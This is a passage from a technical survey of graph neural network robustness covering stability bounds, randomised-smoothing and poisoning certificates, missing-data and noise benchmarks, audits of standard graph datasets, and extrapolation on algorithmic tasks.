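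The stability bound is informative for Cora largely because the graph's hub makes the obvious limit so large. If the learned weights neither lengthen nor shorten vectors, the stability bound for two layers is about 1,430 times the length of the input, while the obvious limit is about 57,000 times. With eight layers, the stability bound is about 10¹⁷ times the input's length. Gany and colleagues say, more mildly, that an informative bound need not be close to how far the outputs actually move.

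### Why the attention bound never helps

Gany and colleagues also derive a bound for a graph attention network and prove that it is never lower than the obvious limit. The attention weights at a node are positive and add up to one, so two sets of weights are at most √2 apart. They reach this distance only when each set puts all its weight on a single neighbour and the two neighbours differ. The proof assumes this maximum at every node whose neighbourhood changes.

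Changing one edge alters two entries of the adjacency matrix, so the size of the change is √2 by the measure used here (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If B is the greatest length that a node's final vector can have, the stability bound for the last layer alone is

√2 × √2 × √N × B = 2√N B.

The obvious limit is also 2√N B, because each of the N vectors can move by at most 2B. The stability bound therefore equals this limit for a one-layer network with one changed edge, and changing more edges or adding layers only raises the bound.

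This is a weakness of the proof, not evidence that attention networks are unstable. In the first section's example, a new neighbour with a tenth of the usual weight joined a node with 50 neighbours and received about 0.2 per cent of the attention. The weights at that node moved by less than 0.003, but the proof allows for a change of 1.41. Gany and colleagues take a first step towards a better bound by replacing the 1.41 with a limit based on the attention that added and removed neighbours actually receive. This limit will help less if an attacker can find neighbours that receive a lot of attention. For example, a new neighbour with ten times the usual weight receives 77 per cent of the attention when it joins a node with two neighbours.

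### Small movements and changed labels

Whether a movement changes a label depends on its direction and the starting margin as well as its size. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 can swap places after a movement of about 0.03, while scores of 2 and 1 can rise to 20 and 10, a movement of about 20, without changing the label. An attack can therefore move a network's outputs a long way and cause few errors.

A small change to the adjacency matrix does not guarantee safety either. Gany and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of Cora's edges in several ways. PR-BCD produced the smallest change (s = 3.77), although it was the only method that chose edges to damage predictions.

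A low enough bound on movement can still guarantee that a node's label won't change. If a node's list of scores moves by a distance m, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 × m. If the top score leads the next by a margin of 0.3, any movement below 0.21 leaves the label unchanged. The bounds of Gany and colleagues cover all the nodes together, so a total movement of 10 on Cora could mean 0.19 at every node, which is too little to change that label, or 10 at a single node. Guaranteeing an individual prediction requires a bound on that node's movement, which can be compared directly with its margin.

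## Certificates that guarantee a single prediction

A certificate proves that no set of changes within a budget can flip a given prediction. Over many nodes, the share of predictions that withstand attacks is an upper limit on the share that are robust, and the share with certificates is a lower limit.

Suppose an attack with a budget of two edges flips the predictions for 30 of 100 nodes, and certificates for the same budget prove that 45 are robust. Between 45 and 70 of the predictions are robust. The remaining 25 may be robust even though the certificates cannot prove it, or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) describe the robustness of such a node as "merely unknown" in *Collective Robustness Certificates*.

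These limits apply only if the attack and the certificate are for the same model. Many GNN certificates cover a modified version of the network that tends to be more robust than the original, so an attack on the original does not give the upper limit.

### Voting over random graphs

Stability bounds follow a change through the layers of a network. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoid this by using randomised smoothing, which needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input and so works with any GNN. To certify one node against edge changes, it takes four steps:

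1. Delete each existing edge with probability p₋ and add each missing edge with probability p₊.
2. Run the GNN on the resulting graph and record the class it predicts for the node.
3. Repeat this many times. The class with the most votes is the smoothed model's prediction.
4. Calculate the lowest share of votes that this class could have after any attack within the budget. If that share is above one half, the attack cannot change the prediction.

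The fourth step works because the clean graph and the attacked graph can produce the same random graph, though with different probabilities. The GNN votes the same way on that random graph in both cases. The calculation assumes the worst network that would give the measured vote. To construct this network, the algorithm ranks random graphs by how much more likely they are to come from the clean graph than from the attacked one, and assigns the winning class its votes in that order until they reach the measured share. Edges that the attacker leaves alone do not affect the ranking, so the amount of computation depends on the number of changed edges and not on the size of the graph.

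Deletion and addition need different probabilities because real graphs have few edges. The version of Cora-ML used here has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, but nearly four million pairs of papers without an edge. Adding each missing edge with a probability of 1 per cent would give every paper about 28 random edges, compared with an average of six real ones. Deleting 1 per cent of edges would change almost nothing, and noise that small gives a very weak guarantee. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues used a deletion probability of 0.4 and an addition probability of 0.00002, which removes about 3,200 edges from Cora-ML and adds about 80.

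### A two-class example

Suppose there are two classes, the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and adds none, and the top class has 80 per cent of the votes. An attacker then adds r edges. With probability 0.9^r, the noise deletes all of them, leaving a random graph that the clean graph would have produced equally often. The top class still gets 80 per cent of the votes in those runs. In the other runs, at least one added edge survives, and in the worst case every vote goes to the other class. The top class therefore keeps a share of at least

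0.8 × 0.9^r.

This is 0.525 for four added edges and 0.472 for five, so the certificate covers four but not five.

The calculation is different when the attacker deletes r edges. The noise deletes the same edges in a fraction 0.9^r of the runs on the clean graph. In the worst case, all the votes for the other class come from those runs, so its share on the attacked graph would be 0.2/0.9^r. This share stays below one half for up to eight deletions.

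| Edges changed | Lowest share for the top class after additions (%) | After deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 34.4 | 53.5 |
| 9 | 31.0 | 48.4 |

Five added edges would flip the prediction only if the GNN's output changed almost every time its input included any of them. Few real networks are that sensitive, so the true limit is probably higher.

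The deletion column is also useful against attackers who add edges. If someone has already added up to eight edges to the graph, removing them would restore the clean one. The certificate therefore shows that the model, with the same weights, would have made the same prediction on the clean graph. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that many applications need this guarantee because attackers can usually add edges more easily than remove them.

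Even a unanimous vote would certify only six added edges here. With a deletion probability of 0.4 and no random additions, it would not certify any, because an added edge would survive in 60 per cent of runs and might change the vote in all of them. More deletion gives a larger guarantee but removes much of the information in the graph. At a probability of 0.9, a paper with five links loses all of them in 59 per cent of runs, and the GNN can then use only the paper's own words.

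### Changes to features

The same method works for node features. A paper in Cora-ML uses about 51 of 2,879 possible words. If the noise deletes each of its words with probability 0.6 and adds each absent word with probability 0.01, about 20 of the paper's own words remain, along with about 28 random ones. If both probabilities were 0.1, about 46 of its own words would remain, among more than 280 random ones.

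Bojchevski and colleagues measured the largest number of word changes they could certify for each node, averaged over the nodes, for a smoothed GCN.

| Deletion probability | Addition probability | Average certified deletions | Average certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities raised the number of certified deletions from two to between 10 and 19, but these budgets are still small. They cover changes to all the papers in the network together, and rewriting a few sentences of a single abstract could exceed them. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the method to budgets that weight additions and deletions differently.

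### What the vote costs

Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random graphs to estimate each vote share. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took just under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. The guarantee is statistical because they calculated a lower limit on the true vote share at 99 per cent confidence, so up to one certificate in a hundred could rest on an overestimate.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on the clean graph. Adding noise to the words changed accuracy by at most two percentage points and sometimes improved it, but adding more noise to the edges lowered it. Certificates for added edges were the hardest to obtain, because most papers have few edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the edges.

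The standard certificate covers only edge changes among existing nodes. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to attackers who inject new nodes, like the fraud gangs described earlier.

### Certifying many nodes at once

An attacker who wants to flip many predictions has to do it with a single altered graph, but counting individual certificates assumes the attacker can choose a different graph for each node. Suppose ten nodes have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and each node's prediction is certified against two changes. If the attacker can make six changes, the simple count certifies none of the predictions. But flipping a prediction takes at least three changes in that node's neighbourhood, so six changes can flip at most two predictions, and at least eight stay the same.

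Schuchardt and colleagues turned this argument into a collective certificate. For each node, they find the smallest budget that its certificate does not cover, then calculate how an attacker could spread the total budget to reach as many of these limits as possible. To speed up the calculation, they let the attacker make fractional changes. This can only help the attacker, so the guarantee still holds.

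On Citeseer, the average certified budget for word deletions rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget. For word additions, where a different method certified the individual nodes, the average rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Both calculations took less than half a second, but the one for word deletions took more than five minutes on the larger PubMed network.

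The collective certificate guarantees only how many predictions survive, not which ones, so these figures do not mean that any particular node can withstand hundreds of changes. The attacker could still concentrate the changes on one neighbourhood. The certificate also offers no advantage against added edges, because a new edge can bring any node into any other node's neighbourhood, which leaves no part of the graph out of the attacker's reach.

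### Certificates against poisoning

The certificates above assume that the attacker cannot affect training. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to models after Metattack has poisoned their graphs, using 10,000 random graphs and 95 per cent confidence. The resulting certificates can show whether further changes would alter a prediction, but not whether the poisoning has already made it wrong.

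*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* instead covers changes made before training. Its method, ST-GPA, divides the training labels into groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. A changed label affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 80 models cast 50 votes for class A, 19 for class B and 11 for other classes. In the worst case, 15 changed labels move 15 votes from A to B. A still leads by 35 votes to 34, so the certificate covers 15 changes. Unlike randomised smoothing, this guarantee does not depend on random samples.

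To certify against changed edges, the method divides the edges into groups. It assigns each edge to a group using only the features of the two nodes the edge joins, so an attacker who adds one edge cannot move the others to different groups.

More groups allow larger certified budgets but leave each model with less data. With 80 groups, each model for Cora-ML has about ten labels for seven classes. Simple voting was then right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 800 groups of edges, each model gets about ten edges for 2,810 papers.

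ST-GPA fills these gaps with synthetic data. It creates extra labels by label propagation, then adds the model's most confident predictions. For edges, it links nodes that the model confidently places in the same class. This typically restored clean accuracy to between 70 and 80 per cent. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 5 per cent of labels changed, ST-GPA certified 66.5 per cent of test nodes as correct, compared with 68.7 per cent for LabelCert, an earlier method. With 10 per cent changed, the figures were 36.2 per cent for ST-GPA and 32.6 per cent for LabelCert. LabelCert is exact for infinitely wide networks, but can handle only a few dozen labels in practice.

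Edge changes cannot affect a network that ignores edges, so a certificate against them is useful only if it certifies more correct predictions than such a network makes. This baseline reached 74.0 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML, less than five points below the ordinary GCN, and beat the GCN on Citeseer by 70.4 to 67.5 per cent. ST-GPA exceeded the baseline for small budgets, but PGNNCert, a similar method from 2025, fell below it on every dataset in the comparison.

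ST-GPA also relies on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60 per cent of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 per cent did. Certifying against changes to both labels and edges remains difficult. On the smaller citation networks, the method could use only about ten groups and certified hardly any predictions against even one change.

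Nobody knows how far these certificates underestimate the true robustness. A poisoning attack transferred from an ordinary GCN barely changed the accuracy of a vote of 800 models. But the attack was not designed for the vote, and the earlier retests of defences showed how misleading a transferred attack can be. An adaptive attack would have to account for how the method groups the edges and trains hundreds of models, and there is no established way to do this.

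### Attacking the guarantees

EvA's search can optimise any measurable quantity, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used it to reduce the number of nodes with certificates. On CoraML, they attacked a smoothed GPRGNN that had been trained on attacked graphs, and counted the nodes the model could certify against three edge deletions. When the attack could change 5 per cent of edges, the share of nodes that were both correctly classified and certified fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so testing it on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

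The certificates are still correct in this case. In the two-class example, four added edges could reduce the top class's share from 80 to 52.5 per cent. The prediction would stay the same, as the original certificate guarantees. But a new certificate calculated from the altered graph would be much less useful, because it would not cover even one more added edge (0.525 × 0.9 is only 0.472).

EvA can do more harm to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Conformal prediction scores the true classes of some labelled nodes that the model did not train on, and sets a threshold that, say, 90 per cent of those scores reach. For a new node, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set contains the first two. Over many nodes, about 90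 per cent of the sets should contain the true class.

That guarantee assumes that the labelled nodes and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to change edges so that the scores of the attacked nodes no longer matched those of the labelled nodes. The share of prediction sets containing the true class fell quickly as the attack budget grew, though more slowly for a GCN trained on attacked graphs. Because the attack violates the exchangeability assumption, the guarantee no longer applies, and a user who expects 90 per cent coverage gets less.

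In a separate attack, EvA made the sets larger, which makes them less informative even when they contain the true class. For example, a set of all seven CoraML classes is always right but doesn't narrow down a paper's topic.

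## Missing and noisy data, and benchmarks that hide the damage

Most damage to graph data comes from ordinary faults rather than attacks. Sensors fail, patients skip questions, and software that extracts links from text gets some of them wrong. These faults are not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, so they should do less harm than an attack of the same size. They seem to do hardly any harm on the standard datasets, but this is partly because of the datasets themselves.

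### Hiding features on Cora

*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of handling missing node features. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, every method's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) stayed high until 85 to 90 per cent of the features were missing.

The researchers attribute this to sparsity. Zeros make up 98.7 per cent of Cora's feature matrix, 99.2 per cent of Citeseer's and 90.0 per cent of PubMed's. A Cora paper uses only about 18 of the 1,433 listed words, so hiding an entry usually hides a zero. For features that are all 0 or 1, with each entry hidden independently with probability μ, they prove that the information the features give about the labels falls by at most

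n × d × μ × h₂(s),

where n is the number of nodes, d the number of features, s the share of zeros and h₂(s) the uncertainty about a single entry. An entry that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an uncertainty of 1 bit. At Cora's sparsity it is only 0.098 bits.

But Cora has so many entries that the total is still large. Hiding half of them could lose up to 1,433 × 0.5 × 0.098, or about 70 bits per paper, while a label with seven possible values carries at most 2.8 bits. The bound falls below that limit only when less than 2 per cent of the entries are missing, so it cannot explain why models still work with 85 per cent missing. For five dense yes-or-no features, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 2.5 bits per node. Ferrini calls the bound tight in an informal account, but the paper calls it loose in general.

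Redundancy is probably a better explanation. In one of the tests, the researchers hid all the words of randomly chosen papers. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average. If half the papers lose their words, the chance that such a paper and all four of its neighbours lose theirs is 3 per cent. If nine in ten papers do, the chance is 59 per cent. Linked papers tend to share a topic, so a GNN can usually work from whichever neighbours still have words, until very few do. The study also reports that hiding entries reveals little when the features are learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from text or other data. Sparsity cannot be the reason there, because embeddings are dense and spread their information over many overlapping entries.

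### Dense features and realistic gaps

Ferrini and colleagues therefore assembled four graphs with only 5 to 15 features each, most of them physical or clinical measurements. AIR has 430 air-quality stations, ELECTRIC has 2,000 nodes from a model of the Texas power grid, and TADPOLE has 555 patients from an Alzheimer's dataset. The fourth is a synthetic network of 1,000 nodes whose labels come from a fixed GCN, so a GNN with complete data can classify its nodes almost perfectly. Scores fell much earlier on these graphs, often with only a small share of the data missing, though they declined more gently on TADPOLE.

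They also varied which entries went missing:

| Pattern | Which entries are more likely to be missing |
|---|---|
| Uniform | None: every entry has the same chance |
| Structural | None, but a chosen node loses all its features |
| Label-dependent | Those of features that say most about the label, whatever their values |
| Feature-dependent | High values |
| Class-dependent | Values that point to the node's own class |

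Statisticians call the first three patterns "missing completely at random", because the chance that an entry is missing does not depend on its value or on the node's label. The other two are "missing not at random". For example, heavier patients may be less willing to report their weight, and people with heart disease may be less willing to say they smoke.

Suppose a sensor reads 50 or 150 equally often, and loses 80 per cent of the high readings but only 20 per cent of the low ones. The surviving readings average 70, while the lost ones average 130. Mean imputation, a common repair, fills every gap with 70, which is 60 too low on average. It also discards the information that a reading was missing, which is useful here because a gap usually means a high reading.

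The simplest method in the comparison, GNNmim, keeps that clue. It replaces missing values with zeros and adds a second set of features marking which entries were missing. A node's values (3.2, missing, 0.7) become (3.2, 0, 0.7, 0, 1, 0), which an ordinary GNN takes as input. In the sensor example, the network can learn to treat a marked gap as a reading of about 130.

The researchers scored each method by the area under its curve of F1 against the share of missing data. These are the average scores over the five patterns for six of the ten methods.

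| Method | How it handles gaps | Synthetic | AIR | ELECTRIC | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNmim | Zeros plus markers | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GNNzero | Zeros only | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| PCFI | Spreads known values along edges | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GCNmf | Models the features as a mixture of bell curves | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| FairAC | Fills gaps from neighbours, using attention | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
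| GOODIE | Combines features with label propagation | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The averages hide some large differences between patterns of missing data. On the synthetic graph, GOODIE had the best score under uniform gaps (0.77) and the worst under class-dependent ones (0.59). FairAC beat GNNmim on ELECTRIC in four of the five patterns, so marking the gaps, as GNNmim does, is a strong baseline but not always the best method.

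GNNzero is GNNmim without the markers, so comparing the two isolates the markers' effect. The markers made no difference on TADPOLE but added 0.17 on ELECTRIC. They helped on ELECTRIC even under uniform gaps (0.80 against 0.64), where the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label. The researchers prove that markers have no theoretical advantage in that case, but the proof applies only to an ideal method that averages over every possible missing value. A network that fills each gap with a single number may still need the marker to tell a real zero from a placeholder.

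A model that learns from gaps can also go wrong when their cause changes. If the sensor in the example is replaced by one that loses readings at random, the missing readings now average 100, but the trained network still treats them as 130. Ferrini and colleagues tested this kind of change by training models with half the data missing, mostly high values, and then hiding a random quarter of the test data. In most cases the models did worse than when half the test data was missing in the same pattern as in training. GNNmim still did better than the other methods, even though it learns from the pattern directly and so might have been expected to be affected most.

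The advantage was similar but smaller on RelBench, a collection of large, real relational databases turned into graphs. In a database with 24 per cent of its values missing, adding markers to a model that used mean imputation cut the error in predicting the success of clinical trial sites from 0.424 to 0.375. In another with 12 per cent missing, the error in predicting attendance at events fell only from 0.263 to 0.255. In a nearly complete database of papers, the markers made no real difference.

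### Noise, lost edges and scarce labels

Ferrini and colleagues assumed that every edge and training label was known. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested a wider range of faults with a benchmark called GRL-Safety. It covers 25 graphs and 12 methods:

- two that use only the edges (DeepWalk and Node2vec);
- three ordinary GNNs, including a GCN and a graph attention network;
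- two that first train without labels (BGRL and GraphMAE);
- five graph foundation models, which researchers pretrain on several graphs so that they can adapt them to new tasks (GFT, GIT, UniGraph2, OFA and LLaGA).

The benchmark gives five separate scores for resistance to corrupted data, performance on unfamiliar data, recall of rare classes, fairness between well-connected and poorly connected nodes, and whether explanations identify the edges that matter.

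The main results on corruption cover three academic networks, Citeseer, PubMed and DBLP, and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia pages. Randomly deleting half the edges lowered the graph attention network's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and the strongest feature noise lowered it by 1.3. The two methods that use only edges lost nearly ten points when half the edges were deleted. For comparison, the evolutionary attack EvA nearly halved a GCN's accuracy on CoraML by changing a tenth of the edges near its targets.

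Averaging explains much of this stability. A WikiCS page has about 37 neighbours, so losing a random half still leaves about 18 to average over. Independent noise also tends to cancel, and averaging over a page and its 37 neighbours shrinks it by a factor of about six, the square root of 38. On Citeseer, where papers have fewer than three neighbours on average, the factor is about two.

The choice of features may also hide some of the damage. Guo and colleagues turned each node's text into a 768-number embedding, the kind of feature that Ferrini and colleagues consider unsuitable for testing missing data. GRL-Safety adds noise to the entries instead of removing them, but the same redundancy could help a model recover.

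Scarce labels did more obvious harm. The researchers cut the number of training examples in each of the rarer half of the classes to a tenth of the number in the largest class. DeepWalk and Node2vec then found almost none of the test nodes in those classes on Cora and Citeseer, and OFA found only 26 per cent on WikiCS while doing well on the common classes. Overall accuracy could easily hide such a failure, which would matter a great deal if the rare class were fraud.

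Most methods also did better on the best-connected fifth of nodes than on the worst-connected fifth. GFT's gap was 14.6 points on WikiCS but only 3.6 on a network of photography products. Nodes with few links were also easier to attack in the earlier experiments, so they are at a disadvantage with or without an attacker.

Random noise only approximates real errors, which often come in clusters. If software confuses two genes with similar names, for example, it may get every link to both of them wrong. *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise* (2026) compares graphs that software extracted from biomedical text with clean versions. Models trained to reconstruct node features did about as well on the noisy graphs as on the clean ones, but those trained to reconstruct relations needed a clean graph with well-defined relation types. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating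 Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) provides several graphs that different software extracted from the same texts, and a clean graph to set the upper limit on performance.

Large language models can also fill gaps by writing extra text for nodes or suggesting links. *Toward General and Robust LLM-enhanced Text-attributed Graph Learning* (2025) reports that one such system, UltraTAG-S, beat its strongest rival by up to 17.5 per cent when 20 to 80 per cent of texts and edges were missing, but by at most 2.2 per cent on intact data. These figures come from the system's developers, who removed the texts and edges at random.

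### Do foundation models hold up better?

Foundation models were not generally more reliable than the other models in GRL-Safety. OFA lost accuracy both when features were noisy and when edges were missing. LLaGA handled noisy features but not missing edges, and UniGraph2 did the opposite. Many of the simpler GNNs handled both.

Foundation models led in some tests. When models trained on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier had to classify papers from 2017 onwards, OFA lost the least accuracy, at 9.6 points. GFT's explanations were the best at identifying edges that affected its predictions. But when models trained on well-connected nodes had to classify poorly connected ones, GraphMAE had the smallest average loss, at 6.8 points.

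Results also varied between datasets within the same kind of test. In two of the tests, models had to complete knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and were scored by how highly they ranked the correct answer (1 is perfect). BGRL was the best model on one graph, with 0.231, but among the weaker ones on the other, with 0.088. OFA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.075 on the first graph and 0.186 on the second.

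The comparison may even favour the pretrained models. Guo and colleagues pretrained all the foundation models, along with BGRL and GraphMAE, on nine graphs that included PubMed, WikiCS, arXiv and both knowledge graphs. OFA's pretraining data may therefore have included the later arXiv papers it was tested on. A fair test of whether pretraining helps with unfamiliar data would exclude those papers from pretraining.

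### Perturbing the benchmark itself

A dataset cannot test whether a model uses the graph unless the graph helps with the task. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) checked this for 13 popular graph-classification datasets. They made versions of each dataset with no edges, random edges or every possible edge, and versions with the node features replaced by random values or by a unique label for each node. They tuned three standard GNNs on every version, ran the best one 100 times and compared the distributions of scores.

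If the task needs both the edges and the features, models should do best on the original dataset. They did so only on COLLAB, which contains scientific collaboration networks, and on MolHIV and NCI1, which contain molecules. Five datasets met none of the requirements. Models did better with no edges on Enzymes, a set of protein structures, and with random edges on DD, another protein dataset.

The MUTAG result affects the stability experiments described earlier, which used the same molecules. Accuracy with random bonds was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the real ones, although the real bonds helped on another measure. Changing MUTAG's bonds can change a network's outputs a lot while removing little of the information needed to classify the molecule.

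Coupette and colleagues also measured, without training a model, how much the distances between nodes based on edges differ from those based on features. COLLAB passed their first test, but its networks varied too little on this one, and they recommend dropping it. They would keep MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides, find better-suited tasks for five datasets and drop the other five.

In *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues ran a similar check on three sets of molecules. They replaced the bonds with a Cayley graph, a regular pattern of links unrelated to the chemistry. The Cayley graph matched or beat the real bonds in five of nine comparisons.

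One of the three datasets was MolHIV, which Coupette and colleagues had judged good. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above an inactive one, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Real bonds | Cayley graph |
|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 67.9 ± 0.8 |
| GIN | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 68.6 ± 1.4 |
| Graph attention network | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 67.8 ± 3.5 |

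A network with no links scored 63.8. Having some way to pass messages between atoms clearly helped, but knowing which atoms were bonded added little. Both audits could be right about MolHIV, because a hundred runs can detect a difference of about a point that the three runs used here would miss.

Neither audit covered Cora or Citeseer, but the ST-GPA experiments give a rough idea of how much edges help there. A network that ignored edges beat a GCN on Citeseer and came within five points of one on Cora-ML. An edge attack that lowers a GCN's score on Cora-ML by more than five points therefore leaves it worse than the network that ignored edges.

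### Why Cora suits a GCN

Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, give a mathematical account of which graphs suit which models. They study linear GNNs, which leave out functions such as ReLU, and split the data into the patterns, or frequencies, used in the section on stability. Let λ* be the strength of a pattern in the values to be predicted, and λ̃ its strength in the network's representation after filtering. Under their assumptions, the pattern adds

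cλ̃/(λ̃ + c) + (λ* − λ̃)c²/(λ̃ + c)²

to the expected error, where c is the noise in the labels divided by the number of training nodes.

For example, let c = 0.1 and λ* = 1. The error is 0.09 if the network keeps the pattern at full strength, 0.16 if it weakens the pattern to 0.2, and 1 if the filter removes the pattern entirely. More training data lowers c, which reduces the first two errors, but it can't reduce the third because the network no longer has anything to learn from. The researchers' misalignment score is the total strength of the patterns that the filter removes entirely.

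Misalignment is low on Cora and Citeseer, where words and citations tend to indicate the same topic, so averaging over neighbours loses little. It is high on a network of Wikipedia pages where the words carry most of the useful information. On this network, a model that received the words and links side by side did better than a GCN, which mixes them.

The fraction of links within classes does not show whether a GCN can tell the classes apart. Ayday and colleagues made two separate copies of Cora and used a GCN to predict which copy a paper came from. Every link joined papers in the same copy, and so in the same class, yet the GCN did no better than guessing. Each paper has a twin in the other copy with identical words and identical neighbours, so the network must give both the same answer. Replacing the words with random features let the GCN tell the copies apart, because the twins then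 differed.

Adding links between classes even raised the GCN's accuracy on Squirrel, which already has many such links. On Cora, accuracy first fell and then partly recovered. A GCN multiplies a pattern of frequency λ by 2 − λ, so it erases patterns at a frequency of 2. The added links eventually pushed the highest frequency on Cora below 2. The formula relies on strong assumptions, including that the features and the true values share the graph's patterns, but experiments with ordinary GNNs showed the same trends.

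Alignment also helps explain why damage is hard to see on Cora. When the words and the links carry much the same information, a model that loses some of one can use the other instead. The contextual block model used to measure over-robustness is designed to have the same overlap.

### The case for the standard datasets

The critics rarely present the opposing case. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues include a section on alternative views, but it discusses the success of models that use atoms' 3D positions, not the merits of the datasets they criticise.

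There is still a reasonable case for keeping some of these datasets. Citation networks do contain overlapping information, so a model that classifies Cora's papers with most of the words missing is robust on Cora, though that is no reason to expect the same on a power grid. Old datasets also let researchers check old claims, as they did when they retested attacks and defences. If a GNN does equally well with shuffled edges, the fault may lie with the GNN rather than the dataset. Coupette and colleagues tested only message-passing networks, and another kind of model might benefit from the original edges.

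Better reporting would fix some of the problems without new data. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues want every benchmark to include well-tuned models that ignore the graph, or that link nodes only by feature similarity. Tuning matters as much here as it did for the attacked models. On a large molecular dataset, papers had for years compared new models with a GNN whose error was 0.120. The researchers enlarged that GNN from 3.8 to 22.7 million parameters, retuned it and cut the error to 0.091, compared with 0.083 to 0.091 for the newer models.

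Small changes in design can matter even more. On the Roman-empire dataset, a GCN scored 73.7 per cent with extra layers between its rounds of message passing and a few other additions, and 44.4 per cent without them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues therefore also ask for limits on model size and clear rules about which changes to a baseline are allowed. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) lists the choice of data split and unequal tuning as sources of distortion, and cites a 2026 review by Kurashkin and colleagues that proposes a reporting standard for graph learning.

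For missing data, Ferrini recommends at least one dataset with dense features, one pattern in which gaps depend on the missing values themselves, and one test where the pattern changes after training. Any new method should also have to beat a baseline that fills the gaps with zeros and marks where they are.

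## Extrapolation to larger graphs in algorithmic tasks

Algorithmic tasks, such as finding the length of the shortest path between two nodes, are a clean test of extrapolation because a standard algorithm can compute the correct answer for a graph of any size. Researchers can train a GNN on graphs of 16 nodes, run it on graphs of 1,000 and check every answer exactly. They can make the test graphs as large, deep or dense as they like, and if they alter a graph, they can rerun the algorithm to see whether the correct answer has changed.

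### Straight lines outside the training range

The learned parts of a GNN are mostly small feedforward networks with ReLU functions, so extrapolation depends first on what those do. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens. For a network f and a direction v,

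[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t grows,

where tv is a point far out in that direction, h is a further step and β_v is a constant slope that depends on the training data. The slope is within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε.

The theorem assumes a two-layer network, squared loss and the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, but experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates gave the same result. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted the outputs almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

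Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1, and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at that point. At x = 10 it outputs 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 instead of 100, and more examples between −1 and 1 would not reduce this error.

Networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only with suitable training data. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the network learns a linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the examples surround the origin in every direction. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one input constant in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign.

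### Building the algorithm into the network

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. In each round, every node v updates its distance to

min (d_u + w_uv) over its neighbours u,

where d_u is the neighbour's current distance and w_uv is the length of the edge between them. The node also counts as its own neighbour, at the end of an edge of length 0. If v has not yet been reached and has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with edges of length 4 and 1, its new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6. After K rounds, each node holds the length of the shortest route with at most K edges.

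A GNN with minimum aggregation works in the same way. Its learned part only has to add d_u and w_uv, which is a linear function, so it is likely to stay correct outside the training range. A GNN with sum aggregation has to learn the minimum from examples, and the minimum is not linear. Both networks may perform equally well within the training range.

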